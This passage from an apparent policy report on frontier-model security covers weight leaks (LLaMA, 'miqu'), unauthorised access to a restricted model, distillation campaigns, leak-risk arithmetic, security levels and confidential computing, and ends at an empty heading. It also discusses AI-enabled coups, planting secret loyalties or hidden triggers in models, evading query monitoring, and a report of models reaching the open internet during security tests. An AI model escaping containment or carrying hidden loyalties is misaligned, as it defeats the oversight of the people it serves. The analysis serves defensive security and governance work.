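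A month later xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former xAI employees had brought source code and other confidential information with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. NC Lawyers Weekly (2026) quotes her as finding that "allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" were notably absent. xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, or that the employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs. In June she dismissed xAI's amended complaint without allowing it to amend again. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The rulings addressed xAI's allegations against OpenAI and did not decide whether any employee took code. They suggest that a developer will find it hard to hold a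 rival responsible for confidential information that the rival's new employees bring with them.

Apple's suit against OpenAI is about hardware, and neither company accuses the other of taking a model. *Apple accuses OpenAI of using stolen trade secrets* (Eadicicco and Gold, 2026) reports Apple's claim that a former engineer kept a work laptop after leaving for OpenAI and downloaded dozens of confidential files about unreleased products. OpenAI made a similar accusation in return in October 2026, alleging that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). Apple has concluded that the claims lack evidence, according to *OpenAI vs. Apple* (The News International).

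Federal prosecutors have also charged a former OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with intercepting oral communications. They allege that in September 2026 he hid an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room where executives met government officials. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors also say he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was urging him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. No court has tested these allegations, and AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) notes that the complaint does not accuse him of spying. If they are true, the recorder was meant to capture what executives said about OpenAI's research and plans, which no restriction on the weights would have protected.

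None of these cases involved weights, but that is only mildly reassuring. Companies can sue only over the thefts they detect, and they may prefer to keep quiet about the most embarrassing ones.

### Whether exclusive access could give a few people too much power

The people who run a developer could misuse an internal model without stealing anything. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. For example, leaders of a state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, or the head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on. The danger most relevant here is that senior people in a company or government could have exclusive use of abilities that nobody else can match. Hosted access without safeguards would be enough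 for this, even without a copy of the weights.

The argument from exclusive access has roughly five premises:

1. AI systems will become better than people at work that helps someone gain power, such as hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy.
2. One developer will have these systems for some time before anyone else has anything comparable.
3. A few people inside that developer will be able to direct them without the cooperation of many colleagues.
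4. Neither the models' safeguards nor outside oversight will stop these people in time.
5. Somebody in this position will want to use it.

The evidence for superhuman ability is strongest in hacking. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that autonomous hacking is improving rapidly, citing the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The paper also suggests that the best models may now rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. Breaking into computers is still much less than commanding an army or getting a population to obey, which is a good objection to the idea of a sudden takeover. But the argument also allows for a gradual takeover, in which a group turns early advantages into money and influence while governments come to depend on AI.

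The weakest premise is probably that one developer would be far enough ahead. Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal results at the same Olympiad within days of each other in July 2025, and a group with a lead of a few weeks would face rivals able to defend themselves with similar systems. Automated research could widen a small lead, since the leading developer would have the best model working on the next one and a strong reason to keep it internal. But its rivals' research would be speeding up too, and nobody has yet shown that such a lead would last.

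Past coups needed many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or warn others. A big secret operation at a frontier developer looks difficult for the same reason, because the developer has a large staff and depends on cloud hosts and chip suppliers. Agents reduce the number of these people who need to know about it. Staff can keep a data centre running without knowing what its agents are working on, and a leader who can instruct tens of thousands of agents has less need to persuade colleagues. Today's agents still make mistakes that people have to correct, and their activity leaves logs, so this argument applies more to future systems than present ones.

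Logs and refusals only help if the developer's leaders cannot switch them off. Developers already keep helpful-only models, and a chief executive may be able to authorise their own use of one. A board, a regulator or an employee who reports wrongdoing could still intervene if they know that the model exists and what it is doing. Oversight could therefore make this step of the argument fail, but only if it covers internal use, where outsiders currently see least.

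Most people who work on AI presumably don't want to seize power, and the insiders in the court cases seem mostly to have wanted money or a better job. But the premise about motive holds if, over many years, even one leader among several companies and governments does want to seize power. The outcome requires all five premises to hold together, so it is much less likely than any one of them. Even a small probability deserves precautions, though, because the harm would be so large and so hard to undo.

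Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, among other precautions, sharing frontier systems with several independent parties. This appears to conflict with limiting access to a dangerous model to as few people as possible. The conflict is smaller if the developer gives auditors or a legislature's experts only hosted access to an internal model.

### Legal duties and what remains undisclosed

Lawmakers have begun to set rules for models that developers use only internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for developers' safety teams, compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three call for plans to manage the risks of internal use and for reports on the safeguards and the remaining risk. The guide proposes one report that would satisfy all three. The report would cover misbehaviour by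 the AI and threats from insiders, and examine means, motive and opportunity for each.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers internal use and the protection of unreleased weights against both insiders and outsiders. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. The law also requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model when they make it available to others, but not while it stays internal.

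Companies can voluntarily sign the EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories agree to restrict unreleased weights to the people and software that need access, and to check the backgrounds of staff who could reach them. They send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees summaries at most.

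Developers' own policies leave further gaps. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach its "Critical" level of capability, even if OpenAI never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that a model below that level with its refusals removed could still be more dangerous than any model on sale, and that some internal versions may never be tested to determine their level. It recommends that every developer keep a full inventory of internal models and screen each one for risk.

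Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 comes closest to a public inventory, but it groups models by name, so versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that the company never meant to release appear under the same heading as the public one. Readers cannot tell how many versions lacked safeguards, how many employees or agents could use them, or who could read their weights.

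## How access spreads beyond the chosen recipients

A developer can choose which organisations get a model, but those organisations have their own employees and contractors. Public sources cover three failures in enough detail to trace them from the original grant of access to the developer's response. In 2023 and 2024, weights that Meta and Mistral had given to selected recipients ended up on the open internet. In April 2026, unauthorised people used a hosted Anthropic model, though nobody has reported that they obtained its weights. A model's abilities can also spread without a leak, when competitors distil them through ordinary queries.

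### Meta's LLaMA weights

In February 2023 Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply to download the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Vice reports that government officials and members of civil society could also get the weights. Everyone Meta approved received a readable copy, so Meta then relied on them not to share it.

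Within days, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies spread through BitTorrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. The leak was easy for Meta to notice because people were sharing the files in public, and one user even asked Meta to add the link to its own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

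Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers. Its spokesperson told CyberScoop that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". That could mean an approved researcher passed the files on or somebody got approval under false pretences. Neither news report identifies the person responsible.

In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, whether it had sent any takedown notices, and whether it had considered offering an API instead. The senators argued that Meta should have expected the leak, which seems right because any recipient could copy the file and post it anonymously. But they also accepted that some kinds of testing and development require the full model, so an API would not have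 suited every researcher.

The known harm from the LLaMA leak was small. The senators' examples of misuse included automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, and they expected spammers and criminals to use the model too. LLaMA was weak by current standards, which probably limited the damage more than anything Meta did after the leak.

### The Mistral model known as "miqu"

Mistral, a French developer, gave an early model to a few selected customers to start working with them quickly. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name miqu-1-70b. VentureBeat reported that a link appeared on 4chan the same day and that users began to suspect the model came from Mistral, partly because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's other models. Some thought Mistral had leaked it on purpose.

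Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. He said the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. Quantising a model means storing each weight less precisely, which makes the file smaller and the model slightly worse. A watermark is a hidden mark that lets the owner recognise a copy.

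Mensch did not explain how Mistral traced the leak to that customer. A watermark would have been enough if each customer's copy had its own. If all the copies shared one, it could only have confirmed that the file came from Mistral, and the company must have found the employee in some other way.

Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. By then a takedown would have achieved little. Users in the discussion below his comment, Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, mention that others had already converted the weights back to a more precise format several times. Conversion cannot restore the detail lost in quantisation, and several users begged Mistral for the original, so Mistral kept something of value by giving customers only a quantised copy. That copy was still very usable, and one user was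 running it on a rented server for $30 a month.

Mensch had a reason to play down the leak, and calling the model "old" made it sound less valuable than it was. The Decoder reported that in some tests it outperformed Mistral Medium, then the company's strongest model, so the customer's employee had leaked something close to Mistral's best work.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave selected organisations hosted access for defensive work under Project Glasswing. A small group that hunts for unreleased models and talks in a private Discord channel gained access to the model the same day.

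Bloomberg first reported the story two weeks later, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes its report at length. One member of the group had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group used this permission and guessed where the new model was, based partly on information from a data breach at Mercor, a company that does AI training work for several developers. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes the weak point as the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls of a vendor with valid credentials.

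Anthropic seems to have learned of the problem from Bloomberg. A member of the group had given the reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, and Anthropic responded that it was "investigating a report" about one of its vendors' environments. It has not said whether it had noticed anything earlier. The group had deliberately avoided queries about hacking and asked for things like simple websites. A filter for dangerous queries will miss harmless ones from unauthorized users, which is a weakness of monitoring under hosted access.

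Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own core systems. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the fault lay in how Anthropic or the vendor managed contractors' permissions and was not specific to Mythos. Jungco (2026) noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the vendor's identity and the full extent of the access were unclear. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation.

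David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, said that if a random forum could get in, China already had (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). He offered no evidence, but he has a point about detection. A spy service could have gone unnoticed because, unlike the forum group, it would not have given a journalist a demonstration.

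### What the developers could still do

| | LLaMA | "miqu" | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| What escaped | Readable weights | Readable weights, quantised | Hosted use |
| How it came to light | Public posting | Public posting | Bloomberg's report, two weeks after the first use |
| Could the developer cut off the new users? | No | No | Yes |
| Could it see what they did with the model? | No | No | Yes, as far as its logs and the vendor's go |
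| Could it correct or withdraw the model? | Only by offering a new version | Only by offering a new version | Yes |

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell who was a foreign national, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Meta, by contrast, had no way to disable the leaked copies of LLaMA.

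Records also let a developer investigate after the event. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes Anthropic's search for security tests in which its models had reached the open internet. A developer can search its logs for an intruder's queries in the same way.

Cutting off a hosted user does not undo what the user has already done. If the Discord group had spent its two weeks looking for flaws in banking software, it would have kept its findings after losing the model. Hosted access limits the damage to what an intruder can do before the developer notices. In this case, the developer noticed after two weeks, with a journalist's help.

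### Distillation through ordinary accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. All of the exchanges were with hosted models, and Anthropic did not allege that anyone had obtained weights. It did not sell Claude in China, and it said the campaigns broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

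| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic says it traced the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning; grades for answers; politically sensitive answers acceptable to censors | Request data led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use and computer vision; later, Claude's reasoning | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
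| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request data and infrastructure; timing matched its product plans |

The developers bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts on Anthropic's API and on other companies' clouds. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with those of unrelated customers. The three campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop them.

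A single query from one of these campaigns could look normal, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning in full. But Anthropic noticed variations of the same request arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It responded by using software to detect such patterns, tightening checks on the kinds of account that resellers most often abused, and warning other developers and cloud companies.

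Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A competitor can therefore start learning from a model on almost the first day of general release, which gives a developer a commercial reason to release its best models to a small group first. Thousands of false accounts would be much harder to hide among a few hundred known organisations.

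Limiting access to a small group does not remove the risk entirely. Foreign developers also buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). An employee of a chosen recipient could sell such logs, and the model's developer would see only the recipient's normal use.

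Anthropic's post includes no reply from any of the three companies. Tom's Hardware reports that China publicly rejected the wider American allegations about distillation and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain Chinese AI. Anthropic describes the kinds of evidence it used but does not publish the data, so outsiders cannot check its attributions.

The NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusation in a September 2026 advisory. They allege that six companies, including these three, have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Their support makes the basic claim more credible. But Anthropic had said it was sharing technical details with the authorities, so the two accounts probably rest partly on the same evidence.

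According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory also suggests ways to make distillation less useful. A provider can limit the depth of reasoning in its answers, vary their style, or quietly send a suspected distiller's queries to a weaker model. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

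### How much capability distillation transfers

The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". Anthropic similarly claims that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic supports American restrictions on chip exports, and this claim helps it answer critics who see Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions have failed. That doesn't make the claim wrong, but it is a reason to check it against the numbers.

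If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, an invented but plausible figure, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 26 billion tokens. Developers initially train large models on trillions of tokens of general text. Even MiniMax's total would be well under 1% of a ten-trillion-token training set, so Claude can't have supplied most of the information in these models.

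The exchanges could still have helped a great deal with particular skills. Developers teach reasoning, coding and tool use mostly in later stages of training, which use far less data than earlier stages, and the three companies allegedly concentrated on these skills. Token counts also understate the value of some exchanges. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers, and a grade can steer another model's training even though it is only a few tokens long.

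So distillation probably saved these companies significant time on some valuable skills, but they still had to do most of the work of building a model. A better estimate would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and none of the companies appears to have published such a test. OpenAI's comparison of two student models, described earlier, addressed a narrower question and gave mixed results.

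According to Help Net Security, the agencies object to DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. This is a fair objection to using the figure as a measure of efficiency, but it does not show how much worse DeepSeek's models would have been without that data.

The practice may not be limited to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including one from Moonshot, to generate early training data for its own model.

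Many leading Chinese models have published weights. If a developer distils a hosted model and publishes the student model's weights, anyone can download some of the hosted model's abilities. The student is usually weaker than the original, but nobody can withdraw it once it has been released. This resembles a partial leak, even though the original weights stayed secure.

### The chance of at least one leak

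Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Mythos incident "was bound to happen" because every organisation Anthropic added made it more likely. He thought thousands of people probably had access across the companies involved.

Suppose n organisations each hold a model's weights, and each has probability p of leaking them in a given year. Each then avoids a leak that year with probability 1 − p. If leaks at different organisations are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

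| Yearly leak probability per holder (invented) | 12 holders | 50 holders | 200 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 11% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 46% | 92% | Over 99% |

The group sizes roughly follow the growth of access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web counts 12 launch partners (including Anthropic) and about 40 other organisations. Outlook Business puts the total later in 2026 at about 200. These organisations had hosted access, so the table does not estimate the chance that Mythos's weights would leak.

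The values of p are invented because nobody knows the real one. The LLaMA and "miqu" cases are known because the weights leaked, and nobody has counted the contracts under which weights did not leak. Even for LLaMA, the number of people who had the weights is not public. The table is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the actual risk. With 200 holders, making each one ten times less likely to leak the weights reduces the overall risk from 87% to 18%, about the same as cutting the group to 20 holders.

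The risk of a leak also grows the longer recipients keep the weights. Twelve holders with a p of 1% have an 11% chance of a leak in one year but about 30% over three, assuming they all keep the weights and nothing else changes. The risk should therefore fall if recipients actually delete copies they no longer need.

The chance of at least one leak is the right measure for weights, because one public copy is enough. By this measure, each additional holder adds less risk than the one before. If each holder has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the 13th holder adds nearly 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk, while the 201st adds little more than 0.1. One more holder adds so little for a developer with 200 only because that developer has probably lost control of the weights already.

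For hosted access, the number of leaks and how long each one lasts matter more, because the developer can close leaks one at a time. The expected number of leaks is n times p, or two a year for 200 recipients who each have a 1% yearly chance of a leak. Each new recipient therefore raises the expected number of leaks by the same amount.

### Subcontractors, weak holders and shared suppliers

An official list of recipients can greatly understate n, the number of holders. If each of 12 recipients lets three subcontractors hold the weights, there are 48 holders, and at a yearly risk of 1% per holder, the combined risk rises from 11% to 38%. The developer may have checked the 12 recipients and never heard of the other 36 holders. In the Mythos case, access came through a person who did contract work evaluating models, and Anthropic's statement refers to a vendor, so the weak point was probably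 not one of the partners it had announced.

Holders also differ in how secure they are. If each has its own p, the overall risk is one minus the product of their chances of getting through the year safely. Suppose that 11 of 12 holders have a p of 0.1% and the last has 10%. The overall risk is again 11%, but nearly all of it comes from one organisation. Making that organisation as secure as the others would reduce the risk to about 1%, while further work on the other 11 would barely change it. Deliberate attackers look for the weakest holder, so its p may rise simply because the others have improved.

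Leaks are not independent when developers share suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the breach at Mercor to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used and that other attackers had already compromised. The case shows how a fault in a tool that Anthropic may never have checked could help people reach its models. The article goes too far in concluding that Mercor's breach caused Anthropic's, because the group also needed the contractor's permissions. Mercor worked for several developers, so its breach could also have exposed information about the others.

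If the 12 holders all start using a supplier with a 5% yearly chance of a breach that exposes the weights, their chance of at least one leak rises from 11% to 16%. For 200 holders it barely changes, because it was already 87%. If the shared supplier instead accounts for half of the 1% risk that each holder already has, the chance of at least one leak among 200 holders falls to about 63%, because many of the failures happen together. That is slightly better for weights, where one leak does nearly all the damage, but it can be worse for hosted access, because a single breach could let intruders in through all 200 recipients at once.

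Anthropic's security tests are an example of failures that were not independent, although they involved models reaching the internet rather than outsiders reaching the models. Stan reports that the same outside partner built all four of the tests that went wrong, so checking that partner's work might have prevented all four failures.

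## Protecting weights that someone else holds

Once weights are on another organisation's machines, their security depends largely on that organisation. Contracts and staff checks help, and a developer can also use encryption and special hardware to let the recipient run the model without being able to copy it. How well this works depends on who is trying to steal the weights and what methods they use.

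### How people could steal weights

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts on AI and security. The study lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen or guessed credentials, defeating the access control system, and going around it. The other five are attacks specific to AI (such as distillation); eavesdropping and other unusual routes into a network; physical intrusion; attacks through suppliers; and bribing, blackmailing or planting people. RAND reports that attackers have used the vast majority of these methods in the real world, though not necessarily against AI developers.

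One of the 38 is finding an additional, less secure copy of the data. Any recipient's copy could be less secure than the developer's. A thief who can't get into the developer's data centre can try the recipient's, which has its own staff, suppliers and locks.

RAND sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources and defines a security level (SL) for each. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 must also meet the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

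| Level | Whom the system can probably stop | Some of the measures RAND suggests |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control; encryption of weights where practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
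| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

RAND does not offer the measures as a complete standard, and an organisation could adopt every measure listed for a security level and still fall short of that level.

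RAND's security levels only include protection against insiders from SL3 up, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A recipient at SL2 with strong passwords and a guarded building could still lose the weights to one employee, as Mistral's early customer did.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit it to the low tens, which would be hard for a developer with several hosts.

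The same measures can also protect weights less well in some countries than in others. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. It warns that organisations will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home. A developer choosing recipients abroad therefore has to consider the host government as well as the company.

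### Later standards and what developers disclose

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to achieve it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of a standard. It is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

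Under the draft, weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that the organisation has tested and signed. Anyone who enters the secure area without an escort needs the highest grade of vetting and may not work there alone.

These rules leave little room for outside recipients. The draft is mainly for a developer whose models are about to automate AI research and who would gain more from using such a model internally than from selling it. A partner could use the model only from a site that met the same requirements, so an ordinary bank or software company could not hold the weights or use a hosted version over the internet. Developers will probably not apply SL5 to models they want partners to use widely.

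A recipient might also learn much that protecting the weights doesn't cover. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scheme to knowledge of how to build models, listing 44 kinds of attack and defining five levels of its own. Some of this knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A licensee that receives training code along with the weights, as Microsoft apparently does, has to protect both.

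The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, points out that developers do not publicly state which security level they have reached, and says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Keeping weights on laptops would fall short of RAND's measures for SL2, though practice may have changed since the talk. In its work on algorithmic insights, RAND says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels.

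Companies' published policies are more encouraging, but they are promises. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All but one, from the South Korean company Naver, include measures to secure weights. The policies generally call for stronger security as models become more dangerous. An outsider can't tell from a policy whether a company has put its measures in place, or whether they also protect copies of the weights held by its hosts.

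In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues question whether voluntary commitments are adequate, given competitive pressure and companies' inconsistent approaches. They studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. They expect government-enforced standards to provide the most security of four options for AI, and to cost companies the most. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve the problem. This seems right, since a developer pays the whole cost of better security but would bear only part of the harm from a theft.

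### The RUSI risk matrix

RAND's levels rate defences by how strong an attacker they can stop. A matrix by Hurel and colleagues at RUSI instead relates each kind of access to what could go wrong with it. They consulted 39 experts from AI developers, evaluation organisations, government and elsewhere, both individually and in three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants commented on drafts of the matrix between workshops, and they and other specialists reviewed the paper in early 2026.

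The matrix covers eight types of access, though the paper's text says six in one place and seven in others. A "high" rating means that the access is a main mechanism for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps in a meaningful way, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. Four of the eight types matter most for recipients:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Manipulation of the model | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its permission |
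|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not rated | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals, including weights | High | Not rated | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing internals, including weights | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Read access to the weights carries a high risk of theft because anyone who has it may be able to copy them exactly, whereas someone who can only query the model can at best distil it.

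Changing the weights rates high for manipulation because it lets someone remove refusals or plant a hidden trigger, and it affects everyone who later uses that copy. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, leaves the weights unchanged.

The harm from a manipulated copy depends on who uses it. If a bank secretly alters its own copy, the developer's original stays the same and only the bank's users are affected. A cloud company that sells the model to thousands of customers could expose all of them to the same hidden fault.

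The matrix's row for computers is the closest to a host's position, but it probably understates the risk of theft from an ordinary server. The row lists only side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signals such as timing or power use. A host that controls an unprotected server can read its memory directly, so the rating for reading weights fits such a host better.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings show how much a type of access contributes to an attack, but they cannot be used to work out the probability of an attack or a leak. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how much access evaluators get, though the paper does not necessarily represent Google's views. The matrix covers only outside evaluators of closed models. Applying it to licensees or hosts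 is reasonable, but the experts did not rate those cases.

The paper recommends that developers prevent theft by providing access to weights inside protected environments that block export. This is easiest on the developer's own machines and requires encrypted delivery of the weights on someone else's.

### Encrypted delivery, step by step

With confidential computing, a developer can send weights to a host that is not meant to be able to read them. The details vary between products, but the process is roughly as follows:

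1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the file to the host and keeps the key.
2. The host starts a server with software that the developer has approved. As the software loads, the hardware calculates a hash of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The developer sends the server a new random number. The hardware combines it with the hash and signs the result, using a secret key that the manufacturer has built into the chip. This signed evidence is the attestation.
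4. The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records to make sure that a genuine chip produced it. It also compares the hash with that of the approved software. The random number prevents the host from sending an old attestation again.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the key to the weights in a form that only the protected environment on that server can decrypt.
6. The server decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model. Queries go in and answers come out, while an administrator who inspects the memory should see only encrypted data.

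A large model runs on many chips, so the developer has to check all of them, and the data must stay encrypted as it travels between them. The approved software can also check a hash of the weights, which would prevent the host from secretly substituting an altered model.

The developer can later withhold the key, which leaves the host with an encrypted model it cannot run. Protected memory loses its contents when the server restarts, so the host has to request the key again, and the developer can refuse. To be able to stop a server that is already running, the developer can design the software to request permission regularly, such as every 24 hours, and to erase the key if no permission arrives.

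This solves much of the problem of recalling a copy, because the developer no longer has to verify that the host has deleted every file, as long as nobody extracted the key or the weights while the model was running. The software can also send the developer a record of queries.

An isolated site cannot request permission over a network. At a laboratory such as Los Alamos, the developer's staff could bring a new key in person every few months, or the developer could leave a permanent key and give up its ability to end access.

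### Where protected memory fails

The biggest weakness for weights at an outside host is physical access. Thiergart and colleagues report that the makers of commercial AI chips do not design them to withstand physical attacks, such as someone opening the server and attaching equipment to it. At the developer's own data centre, an attacker would first have to get into the building, but a host already owns the building and can work on its servers undisturbed.

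Accelerators, the chips that run AI models, may also depend on other parts of the server for protection. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checks rely on a protected environment in the server's central processor. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose weights even if the accelerator worked as designed.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is secure. If the approved software has a flaw, the server will still produce a valid attestation, and an attacker may get in. Thiergart and colleagues also warn of "composition attacks", which combine several permitted operations to do something nobody meant to permit. For example, the model might need one operation that moves weights between chips and another that writes answers to ordinary memory. An attacker who could run them in the wrong order might write the weights to ordinary memory.

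According to the draft standard, current products lack a defence against composition attacks, but it describes two defences that look promising. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator checks the sequence of tasks and does not have to trust the central processor. Alternatively, a developer could merge many small operations into a few larger ones and verify that no combination of them leaks weights. The developer would not need the chipmaker's help, but the engineering might be more complex.

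A host may also learn something through side channels, such as how long calculations take, without reading the protected memory. RAND's experts gave very different estimates of how feasible such attacks are. RAND's measures for SL5 include adding noise to side-channel signals and making every calculation take the same time, which would presumably slow the service.

The developer also has to trust the chipmaker, because someone who altered a chip during manufacture could add a way to bypass every other protection. Thiergart and colleagues recommend testing a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host cannot read the memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned code. These tests would catch a feature that doesn't work, but could easily miss a deliberately hidden fault.

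Encryption does not stop people who are allowed to query a model from distilling it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists protected memory as a safeguard against both extraction and distillation, but protected memory helps only when the thief needs access to the model's internals.

Even so, confidential computing is probably the most useful technical protection for weights at a host. An administrator who might otherwise copy the weights with only a password and a few commands needs physical access, specialist skill or an undiscovered flaw. That should stop most criminals and dishonest employees, but it is much less reassuring if a capable state can pressure the host.

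Progress on confidential computing has been slower than the experts would like. In 2024 RAND found overwhelming agreement that it was an important next step, but considered it not yet ready for everyday use. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to rank possible improvements. Protecting weights, code and data with confidential computing came fourth in importance, so they evidently thought much of the work remained. The two studies aren't fully independent, because they share some authors and advisers.

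### Limits on outgoing data

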